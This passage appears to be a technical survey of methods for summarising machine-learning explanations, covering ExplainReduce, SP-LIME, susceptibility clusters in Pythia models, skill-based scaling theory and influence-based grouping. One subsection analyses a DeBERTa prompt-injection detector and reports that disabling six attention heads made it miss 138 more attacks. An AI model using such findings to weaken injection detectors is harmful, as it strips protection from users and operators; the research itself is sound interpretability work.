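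On most datasets, about five surrogates predicted the model as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. The error fell quickly as the selection grew to five, then levelled off. The minimum-loss and balanced objectives gave lower errors than maximum coverage, and all three beat random selection. The balanced objective also achieved nearly as much coverage as the maximum-coverage objective, and its errors changed little when λ or the threshold varied within a wide range.

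A selection of five can beat the full set, probably because a surrogate that fits many inputs depends less on the noise in any single explanation. When the average error levels off at five, a sixth surrogate would reduce it very little, but the model could still have more than five modes if the remaining ones are rare. For example, if the selected surrogates are wrong by 0.5 on one input in a thousand, this adds only 0.0005 to the average error.

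Averages can also hide errors on the input that a surrogate is supposed to explain. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a surrogate matched its model much less closely near that input than across the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points were further away, where the two agreed more.

To find out how many initial explanations the method needs, the researchers ran it on random subsets of the full set. The error of the five selected surrogates levelled off quickly as the subsets grew, and the researchers made 500 explanations the default for datasets of any size. A sample that small will probably miss a mode that applies to one input in a thousand.

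These results suggest that the method can handle more data without needing much more computation or a larger set of selected explanations. They don't show what happens with a larger model, because the experiments didn't compare small and large models on the same data.

### Four planted groups

Only one of the experiments tests whether ExplainReduce recovers known modes. The researchers created artificial inputs in four clusters and computed each cluster's outputs with a different random linear rule, plus noise. They produced explanations with SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slope over points around an input, and selected surrogates by maximum coverage. ExplainReduce assigned most unseen inputs to the surrogate that matched their cluster, and the selected surrogates' weights were close to those of the clusters' rules.

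This is direct evidence that mutual prediction can separate modes, but the test is fairly easy. Each cluster occupied its own region, so an input's location was a strong clue to which rule applied, whereas reviews in different modes may be mixed together, like the two reviews of war films in the earlier example. The rules were also linear, like the surrogates. The researchers present the match in plots, without an error rate, and report it only for four groups. ProToMEx recovered planted patterns less well when there were ten or twenty, and ExplainReduce might also do worse with more groups.

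In another case study, a random forest classified simulated jets (sprays of particles from proton collisions) as produced by either a quark or a gluon. ExplainReduce reduced 500 SLISEMAP explanations to four. These agreed with physical theory, for example in treating wider jets as generally more gluon-like. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but the random forest could still have learned four variations on one rule that physicists would recognise.

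### Comparison with SP-LIME and GLocalX

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the balanced version of ExplainReduce with SP-LIME and with GLocalX, a method that merges local if-then rules into a global set. On Adult, the dataset about incomes, ExplainReduce matched or beat the other methods in prediction error, on both training inputs and new ones, and in coverage of the training inputs. The results were similar on the other datasets, except that GLocalX was slightly better at classifying telescope data.

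An advantage for ExplainReduce over SP-LIME is unsurprising, because ExplainReduce selects surrogates by how well they predict and SP-LIME selects them by which features they mention. The comparison with GLocalX is less informative, because the rules GLocalX merges predict so poorly that every selection method matched the full set with only a few of them. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from it. The difference in speed is clearer, with ExplainReduce and SP-LIME each making their selection in seconds and GLocalX taking hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware.

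On the Adult dataset, a single weighted sum for all the data predicted the model's outputs for new people better than the full set of local explanations did, which is a reason for caution about local explanations in general. However, the weighted sum was within the error threshold for only about 60% of people, and the local explanations did better on the training data.

This reversal may come from how ExplainReduce matches inputs with surrogates. For a training input, it uses the selected surrogate with the lowest error, which it needs the model's output to find. For a new input, it uses the surrogate assigned to the nearest training input. The selection may therefore contain a suitable surrogate for a new input that the method doesn't choose.

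### Good predictions without good explanations

Choosing a surrogate after seeing the output also makes high coverage too easy to achieve. Suppose a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is an absolute error of 0.10. Five surrogates that ignore the input and always predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover every input without explaining any output. Instance coverage is therefore convincing only if the rule that assigns surrogates to inputs doesn't use the output. The researchers' tests on unseen data meet this condition, but their coverage figures for training data don't.

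A surrogate can also predict a model well because the surrogate and the model both usually get the right answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when they asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. Adding explanations had little effect on their predictions.

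When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the highest-scoring explanations only named the predicted class. They revealed what the labels meant but nothing about how the classifier worked.

The same could happen with mutual prediction. If one mode relies on praise and another on directors' names, and both usually give the correct label, their surrogates may look interchangeable on easy reviews. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, because these depend more on how the classifier works than its correct predictions do. A researcher could apply this to ExplainReduce by calculating a separate loss matrix for the reviews that the classifier gets wrong.

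### The Spam dataset

One of the twelve datasets, Spam, describes emails in a table of 4,601 rows and 57 columns. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), forty-eight columns give the percentage of an email's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order". Six give the percentage of its characters that match a particular character, and three measure runs of capital letters. The data file doesn't include the text of the emails, so the classifier in the experiment used only these numbers.

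This makes Spam another tabular stand-in for text, like the airline queries in the tests of MAME, so good results on it are evidence about tabular data. Every email has a value in all 57 columns, even if many are zero, so a surrogate for one email can use the same columns to predict the output for any other.

The dataset also illustrates why two surrogates can agree when only one is right about the model. The legitimate emails came from particular people's work and personal mail, so the name "george" and the area code "650" are both signs that an email isn't spam. Suppose the two always appeared together and the classifier used only "george". A surrogate with all its weight on "650" would predict the outputs just as well as one with all its weight on "george". You could find out which one the classifier uses only by editing the emails and running it again.

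### Two reviews with no words in common

Applying ExplainReduce to ordinary LIME explanations of text raises a more basic problem, which is that each surrogate has weights only for the words in the text it explains. As Mardaoui and Garreau note, LIME's shortened copies of a text contain no new words. For another text that shares none of those words, the surrogate predicts just its intercept, the constant in the weighted sum.

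Suppose LIME produces these surrogates for two invented reviews:

- P, "Superb cast, moving story": 0.55 + 0.25 × superb + 0.12 × moving
- Q, "Dull plot, tedious dialogue": 0.50 − 0.26 × dull − 0.16 × tedious

The table shows what they predict for each other's reviews and for a third one. The numbers are probabilities that the review is positive.

| Review | Classifier's output | Prediction by P's surrogate | Prediction by Q's surrogate |
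|---|---|---|---|
| P, "Superb cast, moving story" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Q, "Dull plot, tedious dialogue" | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| R, "An excellent, gripping drama" | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

P's surrogate predicts 0.55 for both Q and R, because neither contains any of its words. The classifier probably treats P and R alike, since both are praise, but the surrogate's prediction for R is off by 0.36. A surrogate may therefore fail to predict the output for another review only because the reviewers chose different words, so the failure doesn't show that the two reviews belong to different modes.

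Real reviews usually share words such as "the" and "film", but these tend to have small weights, so the prediction stays close to the intercept. Most entries in the loss matrix would then measure how far a surrogate's intercept is from the model's output for a review.

Some surrogates would do well on such a matrix by accident. If a long review is so full of praise that the classifier's output stays near 0.95 when LIME deletes some of the words, LIME would give every word a weight close to zero and set the intercept near 0.95. The surrogate would predict about 0.95 for nearly any review. A long, hostile review could likewise produce a surrogate that always predicts about 0.05.

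With a threshold of 0.10, those two surrogates would cover every review that the classifier scores above 0.85 or below 0.15. Many classifiers score most inputs in those ranges, so ExplainReduce might well select this pair. The reader would then see two explanations in which no word matters. Using more reviews would not solve the problem, because it would add more pairs with no important words in common.

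### Concepts and embeddings as shared features

Surrogates for text could transfer if they all used the same broader features, perhaps concepts such as acting, plot or humour. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) adapts LIME, anchors and other local methods to use concepts instead of words. Language models identify the concepts in a text, then rewrite it many times so that each version has only some of them. The original method, such as LIME, then fits its explanation to the classifier's outputs for these versions.

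The rewriting is fairly reliable. In a check by GPT-4o, 97.7% of the film reviews rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3 met the requirements. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, using concepts raised the average coverage of anchors from 3.9% to 24.5%. Coverage here is the share of altered copies of the same review to which an anchor applies. It doesn't measure how many other reviews the anchor applies to, which is the figure needed for an ensemble.

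Liu and colleagues also extract the concepts separately for each input. If one review's surrogate has weights for acting and music and another's has weights for pacing and originality, neither surrogate can predict much about the other's review. To use concepts in ExplainReduce, someone would have to choose one list for the whole collection, score every review on every concept and fit all the surrogates to those scores.

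This would turn the reviews into a table again, but with more meaningful columns than a bag of words. P and R would both score highly for praise, so the surrogate for one could predict the output for the other. But the scores would not reveal a mode that depended on something missing from the list, such as misspellings. Like Melody's topics, they could also merge expressions that the classifier treats differently.

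Embeddings remove the need to choose a list, because an embedding model converts any review into the same number of values. A surrogate fitted to those values would make predictions for every review. But a reader can't learn much from a large weight on, say, the 212th value, so someone would still have to translate the surrogate into words and test the translation.

### Which surrogate applies to a new review?

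Even with shared features, ExplainReduce needs a way to choose a surrogate for a new input. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the nearest training input, measured by the straight-line distance between rows of the table. They acknowledge that this has obvious limitations and recommend using a distance that suits the data. The method compares inputs rather than the contents of explanations, and for text the choice of distance matters a great deal.

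*Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) compared two such choices, TF-IDF and an embedding model called Specter. TF-IDF compares the words in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones. On average, fewer than half of a document's ten nearest neighbours by TF-IDF were among its hundred nearest by Specter.

Embedding models can also differ in which texts they rate as similar. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the ten passages that each model retrieved for a query and found little overlap between most models, although a few gave similar results. If ExplainReduce used embedding distances, changing the embedding model could change which explanation a review receives, even if the classifier and the selected surrogates stayed the same.

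Two texts may also be close only because they share a subject, even if the classifier treats them differently. Seppäläinen and colleagues name a related problem as their method's main limitation. The selection does not account for where the inputs for each surrogate lie, so if the inputs for two surrogates are mixed together, the nearest neighbour will often point to the wrong surrogate.

A researcher could measure this by comparing, for each unseen review, the error of the surrogate assigned by distance with the error of the best surrogate in the selection. A large gap would suggest that assigning by distance matches reviews to the wrong explanations, although some gap would appear by chance because the best surrogate is chosen after seeing the output. If both errors were large, the selection would lack a suitable explanation.

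## Susceptibility clusters: grouping predictions by how parts of a language model respond

ExplainReduce needs features that every text shares. Lists of words don't provide these, but the parts of a language model do, because every text passes through the same parts. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measure how each part of a model responds to a prediction, then group predictions with similar responses. Predictions in the same group may have no words in common, and a word can appear in more than one group. An ensemble explanation could then show an example from each group.

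### Parts of the model as columns

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, Pythia-14M, a small research model with 14 million weights (adjustable numbers), gives a probability to each of 50,304 possible next tokens. Its attention heads are units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, after "The doctor near the actor", a head might carry information about "doctor" forward to help predict the verb.

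Gordon and colleagues give every prediction a vector with one number for each component of the model. They describe the components as attention heads, but they count 32 in Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads. The other eight are probably the second processing block in each of its six layers and the two steps that turn tokens into numbers and back. Counting this way matches their total for all six models they studied.

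Each column refers to the same component for every text, whether that text is a film review or a line of computer code.

### What the numbers measure

Each number is a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a system responds to an outside influence. It estimates how a component would respond if the training data gave slightly more weight to one prediction:

χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

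Here w is a setting of the weights close to the trained one. The loss ℓ(w) measures how badly the model does on this prediction, and L(w) is the model's average loss over all the data. φ(w) is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights have moved. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.

The table shows invented values for one component, four settings of its weights and three predictions. The last three columns give each prediction's loss minus the average loss.

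| Setting | Rise in average loss, φ | Prediction P | Prediction Q | Prediction R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| **Susceptibility χ** | | **−0.025** | **+0.025** | **0** |

Disturbing this component worsens P more than it worsens the average prediction, so P depends on the component more than average. Q depends on it less than average, and R depends on it about as much as average.

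*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why a covariance predicts the response to a change in the data. Giving P more weight makes settings with a high loss on P less likely. In the table, φ is also high in those settings, so its average falls. Researchers can therefore use the covariance to estimate the response without retraining the model.

Gordon and colleagues sampled 400 settings of the weights for each model. Their algorithm takes small random steps, biased towards both lower loss and the trained weights.

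### Modes as patterns in the data

Madsen and colleagues use "mode" for a way in which a model behaves, but Gordon and colleagues use it for a pattern in the data. They imagine a table of the true probability of each possible next token in each possible context, with a row for each token and a column for each context. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler tables. Each simpler table multiplies a pattern across the contexts by a pattern across the tokens, and its singular value measures its size. Each such pair of patterns is a mode.

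Their example concerns what follows a full stop. One context always continues with a capitalised word, a second always with a new line, and a third with either, with equal probability. If the three contexts are equally common, the decomposition gives two modes, with singular values of 0.71 and 0.58. The table shows how the modes add up to the true probabilities.

| Next token | Context that takes a capital | Context that takes a new line | Context that takes either |
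|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| New line | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The first mode gives both continuations a probability of 0.5 in every context. The second separates contexts that call for a capital from those that call for a new line. The ambiguous context does not contribute to the second mode because it provides no evidence about that distinction.

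Gordon and colleagues then prove that a prediction's vector is a weighted sum:

χ(prediction) = Σ (how strongly a pair of patterns accounts for the prediction) × (the model's response to that pair) − a constant

The sum runs over all pairs of a context pattern and a token pattern. The weights depend only on the data, and the responses depend on the model. Two predictions therefore have similar vectors if their tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pattern that the model has not learned. For example, a model that had never learned when to start a new line would respond to both kinds of full stop in the same way.

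This gives a reason to expect clusters, but nobody has checked them against the modes of real text, which can't be computed because the true probability of every token in every context is unknown. The theory also doesn't imply that each mode produces one cluster. In Pythia-14M, one cluster consists mostly of new lines after full stops, while at least eight contain capitalised words after full stops. Some of the eight may reflect finer patterns, such as the difference between "However" and "These".

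### Finding 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 predictions from each of 13 collections of text, including emails, legal opinions, medical papers and code. They rescaled each column of the resulting 780,000 vectors and subtracted each vector's average to remove a response that nearly all predictions share. They then linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer vectors.

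They looked for groups with a low conductance:

conductance = (total strength of links leaving the group) / (total strength of all links of its members)

If a group's members have links with a total strength of 100, and links to outside the group account for 10 of that, the group's conductance is 0.1. Random groups have a conductance close to 1.

To find a group, the algorithm picks a random prediction and follows links from it at random, jumping back to the start about once every thousand steps. It ranks the other predictions by how often it reaches them and cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. If the best cut includes almost everything the algorithm reached, the starting point was in a dense central mass without clear boundaries, and the algorithm sets those predictions aside. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20. This procedure does not need the number of groups in advance,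 unlike the spectral clustering in SpRAy.

The result was 510 clusters, which average 976 predictions each and together hold about 498,000, or 64% of the total. An ensemble with an example from every cluster would therefore leave more than a third of the predictions unrepresented.

The clusters separate different uses of the same token and group different tokens that are used in similar ways, whereas a bag of words does neither. The opening bracket in "f(x)" is in a different cluster from the one in the multiple-choice label "(a)", and an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject, and the letters h, u, y, o and w share another when they name variables after a multiplication sign.

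Most of the patterns concern grammar, punctuation, code and mathematical notation, as one would expect from such a small model. It is therefore unclear whether the method would find modes like reliance on praise or on a director's name.

### How good the clusters are

Two checks suggest the clusters are more than noise. Gordon and colleagues read predictions from a random sample of clusters and found that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the predictions. They also repeated the analysis with random noise added to the weights, without the pull towards lower loss. This produced only 288 clusters, smaller on average, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

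The third check used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the predicted token in at least 80% of the texts sampled from that cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a matching feature. Most of the matching features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of predictions in other clusters. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the check used those for a larger model, Pythia-70M, and may have missed some real matches.

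The matches also suggest that the clustering splits some patterns. Three clusters, all containing "and" after commas or list items, match the same feature. Two clusters for the exponent operator in mathematical expressions both match another feature. A reader who saw an example from each cluster could mistake one pattern for several, as with SP-LIME's choice of "dull" and "tedious". So 510 is a poor estimate of how many modes the model has.

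Unlike these checks, a direct test would intervene on the model. It would disable the components that respond most strongly to one cluster and measure whether predictions in that cluster worsen more than others. If disabling either cluster's components worsened predictions in both clusters equally, the two clusters would probably belong to one mode.

### The same clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues computed vectors for the same 780,000 predictions in five larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. They first kept the 510 groups from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance among each larger model's vectors, which was well below 1 in every case. So predictions grouped together in the small model tend to stay together in the larger ones, but this test can't reveal anything that only the larger models have learned.

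They also ran the clustering again from scratch on each model:

| Weights in the model | Clusters found |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 |
| 31 million | 358 |
| 70 million | 254 |
| 160 million | 311 |
| 410 million | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 |

Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in the larger models, but they don't conclude that these models have fewer modes. They suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances are noisier with more columns (410 in the two largest models, against 32 in Pythia-14M), and that larger models may respond to so many patterns that the clusters blur together. The clusters they found in larger models were coherent, and most showed patterns already seen in Pythia-14M.

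Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report a more basic problem with this kind of sampling. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions gave no information about the model. If the same happened in the largest models Gordon and colleagues tested, the vectors would describe damaged versions of those models, much as LIME can describe how a classifier treats broken sentences.

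### A theory of how skills grow with size

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that does predict how the number of modes should change, if each mode corresponds to a skill. It rests on three hypotheses:

1. A model's abilities consist of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not.
2. Some skills are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
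3. The share of predictions that need the k-th most useful skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

If each skill takes up C weights, a model with N weights learns about n = N/C skills, so a model ten times as large learns ten times as many. The part of the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to n^−α. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.083 for the Pythia models, so ten times as many weights would reduce this part of the loss by only 17%. If a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the number of skills also grows with the number of training examples, D, as D^(1/(α+1)). Ten times as much data would then give about 8.4 times as many skills.

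The theory supports the conjecture by Madsen and colleagues that more complex models have more modes, and we can use it to estimate the effect on an ensemble. The table assumes that each prediction needs one skill and that an ensemble shows the ten most used skills.

| Skills the model has learned | Share of all predictions that need a learned skill | Share of those that the ten examples represent |
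|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 39% |

Ten examples would lose less coverage than the tenfold growth in skills might suggest, because the new skills are rare. On average, each of the 9,000 added skills would matter for about one prediction in 96,000, or about eight in a sample of 780,000. Gordon and colleagues reject groups smaller than 20. If the theory is right and the starting figure of 1,000 is realistic, reclustering the same sample would therefore miss most of the new skills, however accurate the vectors were. Counting a larger model's modes fairly would also require a larger sample.

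Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, each of which required a network to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. On each subtask, networks below a certain size failed and larger ones succeeded, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly as network size increased. This shows that the theory can hold for data built from separate skills.

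The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on some tokens drops suddenly at one model size, but for most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, in which case each prediction would belong to several modes. They also accept that learning may be gradual, with no separate skills to count. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) partly supports the idea that smooth curves conceal sudden steps. Clustering tokens by how their loss changed during training revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that consist of several tokens. Splitting each token's loss into parts revealed more skills, including some that appeared suddenly while the token's total loss fell smoothly.

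Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills by grouping predictions. For each prediction they computed the gradient, which is the direction to move the weights in to change the loss fastest. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. They compared the gradients of 10,000 predictions that a small Pythia model had made correctly with more than 90% confidence, and used spectral clustering to divide the predictions into 400 groups. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. Others were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence.

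Here too, the researchers chose the number of clusters (400) rather than measuring it. The cluster sizes declined with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also found that a noisy artificial model of the clustering process could produce similar curves. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

### Three groups of harmless prompts

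The same idea can be applied to a classifier, which makes one decision per text. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a DeBERTa model that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model break its rules. They gave every attention head an influence score:

score = (push towards "injection") × (head's share of its layer's output) × (layer's share of the total)

A negative score means the head pushes the decision towards "benign". Summing the scores of all heads gives one number per prompt.

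For attacks that the classifier caught, the totals formed a single peak. For harmless prompts that it correctly passed, they formed three. The researchers divided these prompts into three clusters by their total score:

| Cluster | Prompts | Median length in characters | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,112 | 2,103 | Long, structured prompts, often questions and answers |
| 1 | 11,377 | 313 | General instructions |
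| 2 | 6,942 | 115 | Very short tasks, such as translation |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that the model reaches a benign decision in several ways. They may be right, but the total score doesn't show which heads were responsible. A prompt with scores of +0.3 and −0.1 on two heads has the same total as one with those scores swapped. The clusters also differ greatly in prompt length, so a single mechanism that gives different totals for short and long prompts could also produce the peaks. Clustering the full lists of scores would be more informative, and comparing prompts of equal length would show whether the groups remain.

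The researchers disabled the six heads with the highest scores for correctly passed prompts. The classifier then passed only nine fewer harmless prompts but caught 138 fewer attacks. The researchers suggest that other heads compensate. Disabling separate heads for each of the three clusters would test whether the clusters depend on different parts of the model, but they did not do this.

### Influential training examples

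One can also compare predictions by the training examples they depend on, rather than by the parts of the model they depend on. Madsen and colleagues end their discussion of ensemble explanations by suggesting one built from influential examples, to show "the overall most relevant observations". For a classifier of film reviews, such an explanation might show the ten training reviews that most influenced the classifier's behaviour.

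The influence of a training example z on a prediction z′ estimates how much worse the prediction would become if someone removed z and retrained the model:

influence(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H is a table describing the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The result is high when learning from z would reduce the loss on z′. For a model with 14 million weights, H has 196 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it.

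The approximations are only partly reliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models, one on a full collection of text and one on a version without a particular property, such as sentences with "himself" or "herself". They checked whether the sentences that taught the full model this property strongly influenced predictions that need it. On average, the most influential sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the method and the type of property. An ensemble of influential examples could therefore include texts that readers find hard to connect to the model's behaviour.

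Listing the most influential examples overall would also repeat SP-LIME's problem, since the model might learn the same thing from all of them, so the examples have to be grouped first. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) comes closest to doing this for a language model. Rosser trained part of Gemma-3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses and computed the gradient of each pair. Rosser then used dictionary learning to describe each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 shared directions, or "atoms". One example can contribute to several atoms, which fits the idea that a prediction may draw on several skills.

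Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average similarity between the gradients of an atom's top 20 examples. The five that scored above 0.5 corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The atoms grouped examples by task rather than subject, so a question about history could be grouped with one about science. Some tasks had more than one atom. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, three were for correcting grammar and five for writing code.

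Rosser also tested five atoms by moving the model's weights along them. Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Michaud and colleagues did this with their clusters. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared in the model's answers to 100 questions.

| Atom | Before | Highest after a change | Lowest after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
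| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom affects a real behaviour. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a large enough change to the weights can damage a model's output generally, and Rosser notes that the model became incoherent at the strongest settings for yes/no answers. The experiment also doesn't show that the five atoms are separate, since that would require measuring each atom's effect on the other four behaviours.

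An ensemble explanation could show the top example for each of the 43 more coherent atoms. It would describe what the model learned from these 5,000 examples, but not what it had learned before.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, give another reason to group examples. The usual estimate of a set's influence adds up the influence of its members, so an example with +0.4 and another with −0.4 cancel out, like the two uses of "unpredictable" in an average attribution. They divide the set into clusters that reveal such opposing effects. Weighting the clusters separately also improved estimates of the effect of removing the whole set. They tested this on small image classifiers, so we don't yet know how well it works for text.

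### Working out what a cluster means

Vectors with shared columns make any two texts comparable, but a reader can't interpret the columns. A reader can easily understand an attribution of 0.47 for "handsome", but can't tell from a susceptibility of −0.025 for the third head in layer four whether the prediction has to do with doctors, films or full stops. Readers therefore have to work out what a cluster means from its examples.

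A single example is rarely enough to show what a cluster's predictions have in common. A reader who sees only the prediction of "t" after "3 *" can't tell whether the cluster is about the letter t, variables that follow a multiplication sign, or algebra exercises in general. The reader would also need examples from neighbouring clusters, because Pythia-14M has one cluster for s and t after a multiplication sign and another for five other letters in the same position. At the reading pace in the SP-LIME experiment on improving a classifier, reading one example from each of the 510 clusters would take about three hours, and reading ten from each would take about 31 hours.

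Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a label for each cluster, then reviewed the labels. A stricter test would be to give the label to someone who had not seen the cluster and ask them which new predictions belong to it, as SAGE does with descriptions of a model's features.

Labels based on meaning can also miss differences in how the model works. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, collected 500 answers from the language model Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They grouped the answers once by meaning and once by which internal features had contributed to them. Groups that were well defined by one standard could be poorly defined by the other, and some answers with nearly the same meaning were attributed to very different features. A reader could therefore give two clusters the same label even though the model processes them differently.

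The method also takes a lot of computation, beyond what is usually needed to cover a large collection. Gordon and colleagues used 16 to 40 high-end GPUs for up to five days per model, even though their largest model is tiny by current standards.

One remedy is to choose columns whose meaning is already clear. Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for a reward model with 9 billion weights, which scores answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Their columns were the model's losses on sets of test questions, rather than its components. One set contained pairs in which the better answer was shorter or more plainly formatted. The column for that set shows whether giving a training example more weight would make the model better or worse at ignoring length and formatting.

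Wang and colleagues used these numbers to reweight the training data and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on the pairs with a plainer correct answer, but fell from 88% to 74% on pairs with a longer or more elaborately formatted one. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can predict the effects of changing the data in a fairly large model. The researchers did not cluster the training examples, but someone could do so with these columns. The resulting groups would be easier to label, but they could differ only in behaviours for which someone had already written a test.
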